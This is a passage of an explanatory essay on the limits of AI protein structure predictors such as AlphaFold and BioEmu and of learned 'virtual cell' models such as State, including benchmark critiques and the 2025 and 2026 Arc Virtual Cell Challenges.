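In the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median error for the main chain was 0.96 Å, less than the width of an atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å. Both figures exclude the worst 5% of each structure. For most targets, AlphaFold 2 was about as accurate as an experiment.

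CASP (2026) describes a similar jump for protein complexes in 2022, followed by signs of a plateau in 2024. For each single protein in the 2024 contest, CASP16, at least one team predicted the fold correctly, so *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the prediction of single folds nearly solved. Complexes were much harder. More than 30% of them were very difficult, especially antibodies bound to their targets, and each team got only about a quarter of these difficult ones right (*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*). At those rates, a typical team would have missed more than a fifth of all the complexes.

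Kryshtafovych (2025) reports in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that most of the successful methods in 2024 used some version of AlphaFold. In 2026, EnsembleFold, from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, came first at CASP17 for single proteins, immune complexes and complexes overall, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. EnsembleFold runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best of their results. The rankings only compare the entrants with each other, so we can't tell from them whether the plateau has ended.

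AlphaFold 3 is no longer the most accurate single model either. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, which more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test with proteins and small molecules. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* names ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, which anyone can use. Tamarind had seen many earlier claims of outperforming AlphaFold 3 fail, but it confirmed these in its own tests.

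### Predicting the end without following the path

Protein folding is chaotic at the level of atoms. In atom-by-atom simulations, a tiny difference between two runs typically doubles in about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second) or less. A protein that takes a millisecond to fold goes through about a billion doublings, compared with 170 for the three black holes. Nobody could measure the starting positions well enough to predict each atom's path.

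AlphaFold succeeds anyway because it predicts only the protein's final shape. Like the pendulum slowed by friction, a protein usually reaches that same final state despite different starting shapes and different collisions with water molecules. AlphaFold doesn't have to predict the path to that state, along which errors would grow, so its success does not show that a learned model can overcome chaos.

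AlphaFold refines its prediction of a protein's structure in steps that don't correspond to stages of folding. In AlphaFold 2, amino acids can break away from the chain and pass through one another, and AlphaFold 3 starts with scattered atoms. The network is trained to end near the correct structure, so each step tends to reduce the remaining error. Learned weather models also depend on an archive, the reanalysis, but they step forward through time, so their errors grow from one step to the next.

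This approach needs an archive of solved examples, which for AlphaFold were protein sequences paired with their structures. The network also used billions of sequences from other organisms. When Jumper and colleagues removed two of its sequence collections, the average score on the CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Accuracy also dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

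AI agents that write their own prediction programs also depend on these archives. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that these agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not.

No equivalent archive exists for cells, and a living cell has no end state to predict. Such an archive would have to record the complete contents of many living cells and what each cell did next. The largest existing collections mostly record gene activity, which is only one part of a cell's state.

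### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins have more than one end state. One section of RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control which genes the cell reads, is normally a pair of coils called helices. When RfaH binds to a certain stretch of DNA and to the enzyme that copies it, that section refolds into a flat sheet. Lee and Porter estimate that perhaps 4 to 5% of proteins switch folds like this. If the same share applied to Syn3A, about 20 of its proteins would switch folds.

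In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 fold-switching proteins with two known structures each. They made more than 280,000 predictions and counted a success when a method found both of a protein's folds.

| Method | Proteins with both folds found, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard version | 11 |
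| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 2 with parts of the related sequences hidden | 7 |
| AlphaFold 2 run on small groups of related sequences | 18 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| All methods together | 32 |

Most of these structures were probably in the training data. For seven other proteins whose second folds were not in that data, AlphaFold found both folds only once in about 280,000 further predictions. The confidence scores did not help identify correct predictions. When the team ran AlphaFold 2 on small groups of sequences, about 30% of all predictions matched neither real fold, compared with nearly 70% of the most confident ones.

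Researchers disagree about how AlphaFold 2 finds second folds. Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues argue that it infers them from linked changes in related sequences. When they scrambled the sequences in a way that should destroy those links, AlphaFold 2 found the folds less often. Lee and Porter think it mostly recalls structures from its training data. They gave the same groups of sequences to CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé had trained without second folds, and none of its 1,200 predictions matched the experiments.

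The scrambling test is evidence that the links help, but the CFold test suggests they are not enough if the second fold was not in the network's training data. CFold had less training data, which could have made it worse in general, but it still predicted one fold of each of the two proteins when given all their related sequences.

CFold did much better when a protein's parts moved without refolding. It predicted 57% of second shapes correctly, mostly those involving small or moderate changes.

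Newer models have not solved the problem. *AlphaInterp* compared AlphaFold 3's predictions for 46 pairs of proteins with similar sequences but regions that fold differently. AlphaFold 3 predicted nearly the same shape for both members of a pair, with an average difference of 2.02 Å, whereas unrelated regions of the same proteins differed by 9.25 Å. Apple's SimpleFold missed second folds that versions of AlphaFold can find. The CF-random method does better than earlier methods, but *Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association* attributes some of its success to structures that AlphaFold 2 learned in training. CF-random is therefore most useful when a related protein with the second fold is already in the archive.

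### Binding sites that should no longer work

A co-folding model that had learned the physics of binding should change its prediction when someone destroys the binding site. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested this on AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

They began with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Eleven of its amino acids touch the ATP. They first replaced all eleven with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP in place. In a second version they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket where ATP binds. In a third they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and chemistry.

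With glycine, all four models left the ATP in much the same place. They moved it somewhat more when phenylalanine filled the pocket, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still placed it entirely inside the pocket, and some predictions had overlapping atoms. CDK2 was in the models' training data, so the team repeated the test with MEK1, an enzyme outside that data. Three of the four models again hardly moved the bound molecule.

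Masters and colleagues then used a physics-based simulation to check whether ATP would stay bound to each version of the protein. It stayed bound to normal CDK2 61% of the time and to the glycine version 42% of the time, but never to the other two. The glycine result is therefore weak evidence against the models, and much weaker than the other two results, because ATP may still bind to that version.

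The team also altered 285 different complexes and gave them to AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with confidence above 80, the program placed 78% of the small molecules correctly before the changes and still put 42 to 52% in the original position afterwards, depending on the kind of change. A co-folding model has to put the molecule somewhere, so placing it near the protein is not a mistake in itself. But high confidence in a placement at a ruined binding site could mislead someone choosing which drugs to test.

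Even when a model moves the molecule, that does not always mean it has captured the physics of binding. When the team added one small chemical group to a glucose molecule, Chai-1 immediately moved it out of its pocket, although the altered glucose stayed bound 81% of the time in the physics-based simulation. With three or more added groups, the glucose never stayed bound in the simulation, but AlphaFold 3 moved it only gradually.

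IsoDDE's better results on unfamiliar complexes suggest that newer models depend less on close matches in the training data. But those results don't measure whether a model can detect that a binding site no longer works. A model could fail at this even if it places real drugs more accurately.

### Disordered proteins and single mutations

Many proteins have long stretches that never settle into one shape, and some have no fixed shape at all. AlphaFold 2 usually shows such stretches as loose ribbons with low confidence, which at least warns the user. AlphaFold 3 at first handled them worse because its diffusion model tended to produce compact structures where none exist. DeepMind greatly reduced the problem by adding AlphaFold 2's ribbon-like predictions to the training data. False structures still appear, but usually with very low confidence.

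The warning can also fail. Lee and Porter note that AlphaFold 2 confidently folds some repetitive disordered sequences into neat coils. Even when a ribbon correctly indicates that a protein is disordered, it does not show which shapes the protein takes or how often.

Single mutations pose a different problem. Changing one amino acid barely affects the search for related sequences, so AlphaFold receives almost the same information and tends to predict the same shape. Masters and colleagues give this explanation for their finding that even changing every amino acid in the binding site often made little difference.

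A correctly predicted shape may not show how a mutation affects a protein. In sickle-cell disease, one changed amino acid leaves the shape of haemoglobin almost the same but makes the molecules stick together in long fibres. Other mutations make a protein more likely to unfold. Predicting that requires estimating the balance between the folded and unfolded states, which newer models have begun to do.

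### The range of shapes a protein takes

BioEmu, from Microsoft Research, predicts a set of shapes for one protein, with common shapes appearing more often. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes how BioEmu's developers trained a diffusion model on more than 200 milliseconds of molecular simulation and on measurements of protein stability. It can produce thousands of shapes an hour on one graphics processor. Some are partly unfolded, and others have pockets that drug designers look for and that open only some of the time.

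The model aims to reproduce the protein's equilibrium, in which the shares of the different shapes no longer change. For two shapes A and B, the shares depend on their difference in free energy, ΔG:

share of A / share of B = e^(ΔG/RT)

Here ΔG is the free energy of B minus that of A, and RT is about 0.62 kilocalories per mole at body temperature. BioEmu's error is about 1 kilocalorie per mole, both for the balance between stable shapes and for the effect of single mutations on folding, in proteins like those it was trained on. An error of that size changes the ratio about fivefold. If two shapes are equally common, BioEmu could predict a share for one of anywhere from 17% to 83%. That is accurate enough to identify a mutation that badly damages a protein, but not to predict small changes in how much of the protein works.

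BioEmu draws each protein shape independently, so errors do not build up from one shape to the next. Like AlphaFold, it does not simulate how a protein moves between shapes. Its predictions are closer to a description of climate than to a weather forecast, because they give the shapes a protein takes over a long time but not when it takes them.

A protein's equilibrium doesn't show how fast it changes shape. A protein that switches between two equally common shapes a thousand times a second has the same equilibrium as one that switches once an hour. A cell simulation needs the switching rate if an enzyme must change shape to do its work. Training on longer simulations could help, but fold-switching proteins usually take seconds or longer to switch, and all of BioEmu's training simulations together cover only about a fifth of a second.

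BioEmu also models a protein on its own. In a cell, other molecules crowd it, bind to it or change it chemically. Many proteins, including the pumps in the membrane, use energy from food to stay away from equilibrium, so a pump's equilibrium shapes do not show how much it is pumping.

### What a cell model still needs

Simulating a cell takes much more than the shapes of its proteins. The enzyme formula in the Syn3A model needs four numbers: two constants, the amount of enzyme, and the amount of the substance it works on. AlphaFold gives the enzyme's shape but none of these numbers. The two amounts also depend on what the rest of the cell has been making and using, and they change as the cell grows.

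| What a simulated cell needs | What structure predictors provide |
|---|---|
| The shape of each protein | Usually accurate, if the protein has one main shape |
| How molecules fit together | Often accurate, but unreliable for antibodies and unfamiliar partners |
| The range of shapes a protein takes | Partly, from models such as BioEmu |
| Whether an altered protein still binds its partner | Not reliably |
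| How fast reactions and changes of shape happen | No |
| How many of each molecule there are, and where | No |
| How the crowded interior and the membrane change over time | No |

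## Learned models of how cells respond

When a drug blocks an enzyme, the rest of the cell responds in ways that a drug designer cannot work out from the enzyme's shape. Biologists can measure such responses by switching off a gene or adding a drug, then recording how the activity of all the other genes changes. They have done this with more than a hundred million cells, and several groups now train neural networks to predict the results, with the goal of building a "virtual cell". These networks learn from examples how gene activity changes, so unlike the Syn3A model, they need no list of reactions or rate constants.

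### Snapshots of different cells

A gene's activity is roughly the number of RNA copies of it in the cell. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies for thousands of genes in each of many thousands of cells. In Perturb-seq experiments, researchers add short RNA guides to cells that each lead a blocking protein to one gene. The protein reduces the gene's activity, which biologists call a knockdown. Sequencing also reveals which guide each cell received, so a single experiment can test hundreds of genes. Cells with guides that match no gene serve as controls.

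Sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after a knockdown. Suppose half the control cells have 50 copies of some RNA and half have 150, and the treated cells show the same split. The data would look the same whether the knockdown did nothing or changed every cell with 50 copies to 150 and every cell with 150 copies to 50.

Learned weather models have a much better record to train on than learned cell models do, because a reanalysis covers the same atmosphere for decades, while the cell archives contain no two measurements of the same cell at different times.

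### How State works

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released a model called State in 2025. Adduri, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State*, treat the measured activity of a treated cell as a sum:

measured activity = effect of the treatment + ordinary variation between cells + noise

Ordinary variation between cells can be larger than the effect of the treatment, for example because some cells are about to divide and others have just divided. A network that compares one treated cell with one randomly chosen control may therefore learn mostly from differences unrelated to the treatment. State compares groups of cells instead.

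State has two parts. The embedding model converts a cell's RNA counts into a list of numbers, with similar cells getting similar numbers. It was trained on 167 million human cells. The transition model takes a group of untreated cells and the name of a treatment, and predicts a group of treated cells. It was trained on over 100 million treated cells. The prediction for each cell depends on the other cells in the group. On the largest dataset, predictions became much worse when Adduri and colleagues removed this dependence, and groups of 256 cells worked best.

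To train the transition model, they needed to measure how well a predicted group matches a real one, even though no cell in one group corresponds to a particular cell in the other. If k is a measure of how similar two cells are, then

mismatch = (average k within the predicted group) + (average k within the real group) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

If the two groups have the same mix of cells, all three averages are equal and the mismatch is zero.

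The team tested State on 380 drugs in 50 cancer cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep growing), 90 immune signalling molecules in blood cells from 12 donors, and 2,024 knockdowns in four cell lines. State trained on 30% of the treatments in the test cells and predicted the effects of the rest. On large datasets, it was more than 30% better than earlier methods at telling the effects of different treatments apart. The Arc Institute says State was also twice as accurate in the drug tests at identifying which genes changed, and believes it was the first model to beat simple linear methods consistently. However, a biologist would not have such training data for a rare type of cell that nobody can grow in a laboratory.

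An outside test raises doubts about the embedding. *CellMSA* (2026), which presents a rival way of describing cells, ran State's transition model on four kinds of input, including one from Stack, a newer Arc model.

| Description of each cell | Correlation between predicted and real changes | Overlap between predicted and real sets of changed genes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gene activity | 0.398 | 0.139 |
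| State's embedding | 0.353 | 0.180 |
| Stack's embedding | 0.358 | 0.148 |
| CellMSA's embedding | 0.433 | 0.215 |

State's embedding, learned from 167 million untreated cells, was better than plain gene activity at identifying which genes changed, but worse at predicting the pattern of changes. The test is less informative about Stack, which Arc designed to work from examples of treated cells in its input, without further training.

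### Adding two effects together

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven neural networks with very simple baseline methods. Five of the networks were foundation models, which are trained on data from millions of cells before being adapted to a particular task.

In one test, the networks had to predict what happens when a cell has two genes turned up at once. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs in a line of leukaemia cells. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simple method used only the single genes and added their effects:

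prediction for A and B together = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

Suppose a third gene has an activity of 5, on a scale where each extra unit means twice as much RNA. Turning up A raises it to 7, and turning up B raises it to 6. The prediction for turning up both is 7 + 6 − 5 = 8. Since A alone quadruples the RNA and B alone doubles it, the two together are predicted to increase it eightfold.

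All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this addition. Addition is hard to beat because genes usually act almost independently. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found clear departures from addition in only 5,035 of 124,000 cases, about 4%. A biologist would most want a model for these cases, since addition cannot predict them. But none of the networks was better at finding them than a method that always predicts no change. In the example, that method predicts 5 instead of 8, so it flags the gene as a departure from addition simply because A and B each have a strong effect on it.

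Another test used knockdowns of single genes that were missing from the training data. None of the networks consistently beat simply predicting, for every gene, the average result of all the knockdowns in the training data. Only a linear model that had learned from knockdowns in a different cell line consistently did better than the other methods. Learning from knockdowns helped much more than learning from untreated cells.

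The team used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and did not remove knockdowns that might have failed. But *Systema* got a similar result on ten datasets, where simple averages did about as well as three established methods. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) gives a biological reason. Knocking down any of the many genes involved in growth produces much the same broad response, so the average already captures a large part of the response to be predicted.

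### Whether the scores were fair

According to Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026), critics of these benchmarks replied that the scoring measures were poorly calibrated. A measure can be so insensitive that accurate predictions barely raise a useful model's score.

Suppose a knockdown changes 30 of 1,000 genes by one unit each, and measurement noise is typically 0.3 units per gene. A perfect prediction has a total squared error of 1,000 × 0.3² = 90, all from noise. Predicting no change gives an error of 120. A model that predicts all 30 changes exactly but is off by 0.2 units on each of the other 970 genes has an error of about 129, which is worse than predicting no change.

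Correlations can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making poor predictions look good. Most genes keep roughly the same activity after a knockdown, so even a prediction of no change correlates very well with the measured activity. *The Delta Gap* (2026) argues that predicting responses is far harder than such correlations imply. Correlating predicted and measured changes, instead of total activity, avoids the problem, just as scoring anomalies does for weather forecasts.

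The objection about calibration is sound in general, but it does not overturn the result for pairs of genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated that comparison using the correlation between predicted and measured changes, and again using only the genes that changed most. Both times, adding the separate effects of the two genes still gave better predictions than the learned models.

Later tests have not settled the matter. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer benchmarks in which foundation models do better on some measures, but concludes that "the jury is still out". *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* bases the claim in its title on four datasets. In *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026), predictors that worked within one stem cell line failed to transfer to two other cell lines.

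### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute set up a yearly contest modelled partly on the blind tests of protein structure prediction. For the first contest, it measured the effects of knocking down 300 genes in about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells. Teams received the results for 150 genes, used 50 more for a public leaderboard, and had to predict the results for the last 100, according to BiopharmaTrend. Over 300 teams submitted final entries.

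Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the three scores. One measured the average error across all genes, and another measured how well a team identified the genes whose expression went up or down. The third, the discrimination score, measured whether the prediction for each knockdown was closer to the real result of that knockdown than to the results of other knockdowns.

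The scoring soon caused problems. Almost every model had a larger average error than a simple baseline, but the rules did not penalise teams for this, so the leading teams could ignore their average error. They could also raise their discrimination score by exaggerating. Suppose knockdown A raises two genes by 2 units each, while knockdown B raises the first by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5. A team predicts that A will raise both by 0.5. Adding up the differences, its prediction is 3 units from A's real effect and only 1 from B's, so it fails. If the team multiplies its prediction by 20, to 10 units per gene, it is 16 units from A and 20 from B, so it passes, even though the predicted effect is now five times too large.

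The exaggerated prediction has the direction of both changes right, but someone choosing a dose or a drug target also needs to know how large the changes are. Arc responded during the contest by adding a prize for the best average rank on seven measures. Altos Labs, a company that studies ageing, won it.

BioMap Research won the main prize. Its team combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data, after finding that purely AI-based methods did not consistently beat statistical ones. The 14th-place team used a small model that trained in minutes (pablormier, *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*). Arc concluded that the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all measures.

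### The 2026 challenge

The second contest was harder. Teams had to predict the effects of knockdowns in cell lines for which they received only measurements of untreated cells (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). They could train on any other data they had. Arc used three of the cell lines for the leaderboard and three for the final test, and ranked teams on a combination of six measures.

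Arc announced the results in November. The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399, according to NetEase's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and a team from the drug company Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.3263. Only 0.02 points separated second place from seventh.

The cell lines were new to the teams, but most of the knockdowns had already been measured in other cells. Of the 300 genes in the test, 277 appeared in public data from one widely used cell line, and 298 in data from two others. The top five teams all started with measured results from other cells and adjusted them to fit the new ones. A similar approach had worked best for Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues.

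Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of knockdown experiments in more than 200 cell lines. FlowState had no private data and instead reconciled 222 public datasets from 128 studies. It is unclear from the contest how much of Illumina's lead came from its data, because the two teams also used different statistical methods.

Xaira's entry included X-Cell, by Wang, Karimzadeh and colleagues, one of the largest models released in 2026. X-Cell is a diffusion model that learns by filling in hidden values, and it was trained on data from more than 37 million cells. Before submitting, Xaira combined X-Cell's predictions with data from earlier experiments and then corrected the result statistically, so the entry's third place does not measure the performance of X-Cell alone.

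Arc's analysis of the entries, according to Sina Finance's copy of the article (2026), found that the models were poor at predicting what is specific to each cell type. Among the ten best entries on the leaderboard, the predicted effects of the same knockdown in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the measured effects. Measurement noise makes the measured effects look less alike than they are, so the true gap may be smaller. But David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models added little to a direct measurement in another cell line.

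The models also predicted too many changes. In the leaderboard's cell lines, a knockdown typically changed 22 to 44 genes detectably, whereas Illumina's model predicted about 500. Even if those 500 included every gene that really changed, more than nine in ten would be false positives. Scores were noticeably lower for a brain tumour cell line in which knockdowns had unusually wide effects, changing a median of 102 genes.

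### From an average response to a living cell

Even a perfect score in these contests would show only that a program could replace one kind of experiment, which measures RNA at a single moment after a knockdown. That could still be valuable. For example, a company with 5,000 possible drug targets might use the predicted average responses to choose the 50 most worth testing in the laboratory.

The average is also the easiest part to predict. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* lists differences between individual cells, long-term adaptation and combinations of drugs as harder problems. If the average activity of a gene falls by 10%, every cell may have lost a tenth of its activity, or one cell in five may have lost half. A drug that kills a tumour cell only when the gene's activity falls by half would kill a fifth of the cells in the second case and none in the first. State and the 2026 entries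 do predict groups of individual cells, but Arc found that changing only how an entry generated those cells, while keeping the averages the same, could shift its score by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place.

A correct end result also doesn't show how the cell got there. As *Virtual cells* points out, many paths and mechanisms can lead to the same final mix of cells. The Syn3A simulation follows such a path, but State outputs only a list of gene activities, without a membrane, chromosome or time of division.

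Learned weather models forecast the atmosphere step by step. Doing the same for a cell would require training data on how one state leads to another over minutes or hours, and sequencing cannot follow a single cell for that long. Current models predict treated cells from untreated ones in a single step, so their scores cannot be used to work out how quickly errors in a cell forecast would double.
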